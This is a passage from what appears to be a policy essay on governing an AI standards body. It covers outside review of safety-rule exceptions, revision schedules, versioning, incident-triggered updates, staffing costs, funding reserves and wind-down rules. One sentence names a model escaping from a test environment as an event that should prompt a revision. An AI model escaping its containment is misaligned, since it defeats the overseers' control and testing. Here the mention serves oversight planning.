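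An outside body could limit the damage from exceptions that let a company relax its rules when a rival releases a comparable model without safeguards. It could decide whether the rival had done so, allow the company to relax a specific rule for 60 days, and restore the rule automatically unless the company made its case again. That would be better than letting the company that benefits from the exception decide when it applies.

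Weaker wording doesn't always lead to weaker conduct. In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, although its revised policy no longer contained the old promise to pause. The delay was welcome, but the public cannot count on another, because the next decision will depend on the same executives' judgment under the pressure they face then.

### Choices for keeping a standard current

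A body needs a timetable for revisions, because its members will always have more urgent work. Tests of hacking ability may need replacing every three months, as Hassabis proposed, while a definition of "frontier" might last a year and the rules for appeals several years. The body must also decide what happens if it misses a date. If the standard expires, one delayed meeting could leave developers with no rule, but if it stays in force, nobody has a reason to hurry. A good compromise is to keep the old standard in force but publicly mark it as overdue, and to stop issuing new approvals under it after a further 90 days.

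Every version of a standard needs a number, a date and a list of changes with reasons, and the old versions should stay online. Each approval should include the number of the version it relies on. If a model passes version 3.1 in June and version 3.2 comes out in July, customers need to know whether the approval still holds. The body might accept it until December and then require a new test, or require one immediately if version 3.2 fixes a serious flaw. The Frontier Model Forum dates its publications clearly, but five of the briefs it published in 2024 and 2025 still had "early" or "preliminary" in their titles in July 2026, and its list showed no final version of any of them. Its later technical reports cover some of the same subjects, so readers have to work out which advice still applies.

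The body should decide in advance which events require a revision ahead of the timetable, such as a model escaping from a test environment or a new technique that defeats several companies' safeguards. After such an event, it could have 14 days to decide whether a better rule would have prevented the problem and 60 days to publish a correction. This works only if members report their accidents, as the missing reports in gene therapy showed, so the penalty for hiding an incident should be much heavier than any penalty for the incident itself.

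All this takes more staff than founders may expect. Suppose an authority has 12 tests and replaces each one every quarter, which means writing 48 new tests a year. If each takes two people six weeks, the work adds up to 576 person-weeks, or the full time of about 12 people. At $400,000 each, including computers and overheads, they would cost about $5 million a year, not counting the cost of running the tests on models. The Forum's total revenue in 2025 was $3 million.

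Funders should make multi-year commitments to a norm-setting body that end in different years, and should fund different kinds of work separately. A reserve gives the body more freedom to offend a funder. If three companies each provide a third of the budget and the body has saved one year's costs, it could lose one company and keep its full programme going for three years while it looked for another funder.

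The founders should set rules for closing the body, since the people who wind one up are usually in a hurry or short of money. The rules should settle who can close it and with how much notice, who will destroy or inherit the unreleased models and secret tests, and how long existing approvals remain valid. The founders should also list the body's duties and require a named successor for each. When the NIH ended the RAC's reviews, the FDA was already supervising gene therapy trials, but no national body took over reviewing the difficult laboratory experiments that local committees had referred to the RAC. A list of duties would have exposed that gap during the 60 days of public comment, while the NIH could still have filled it.
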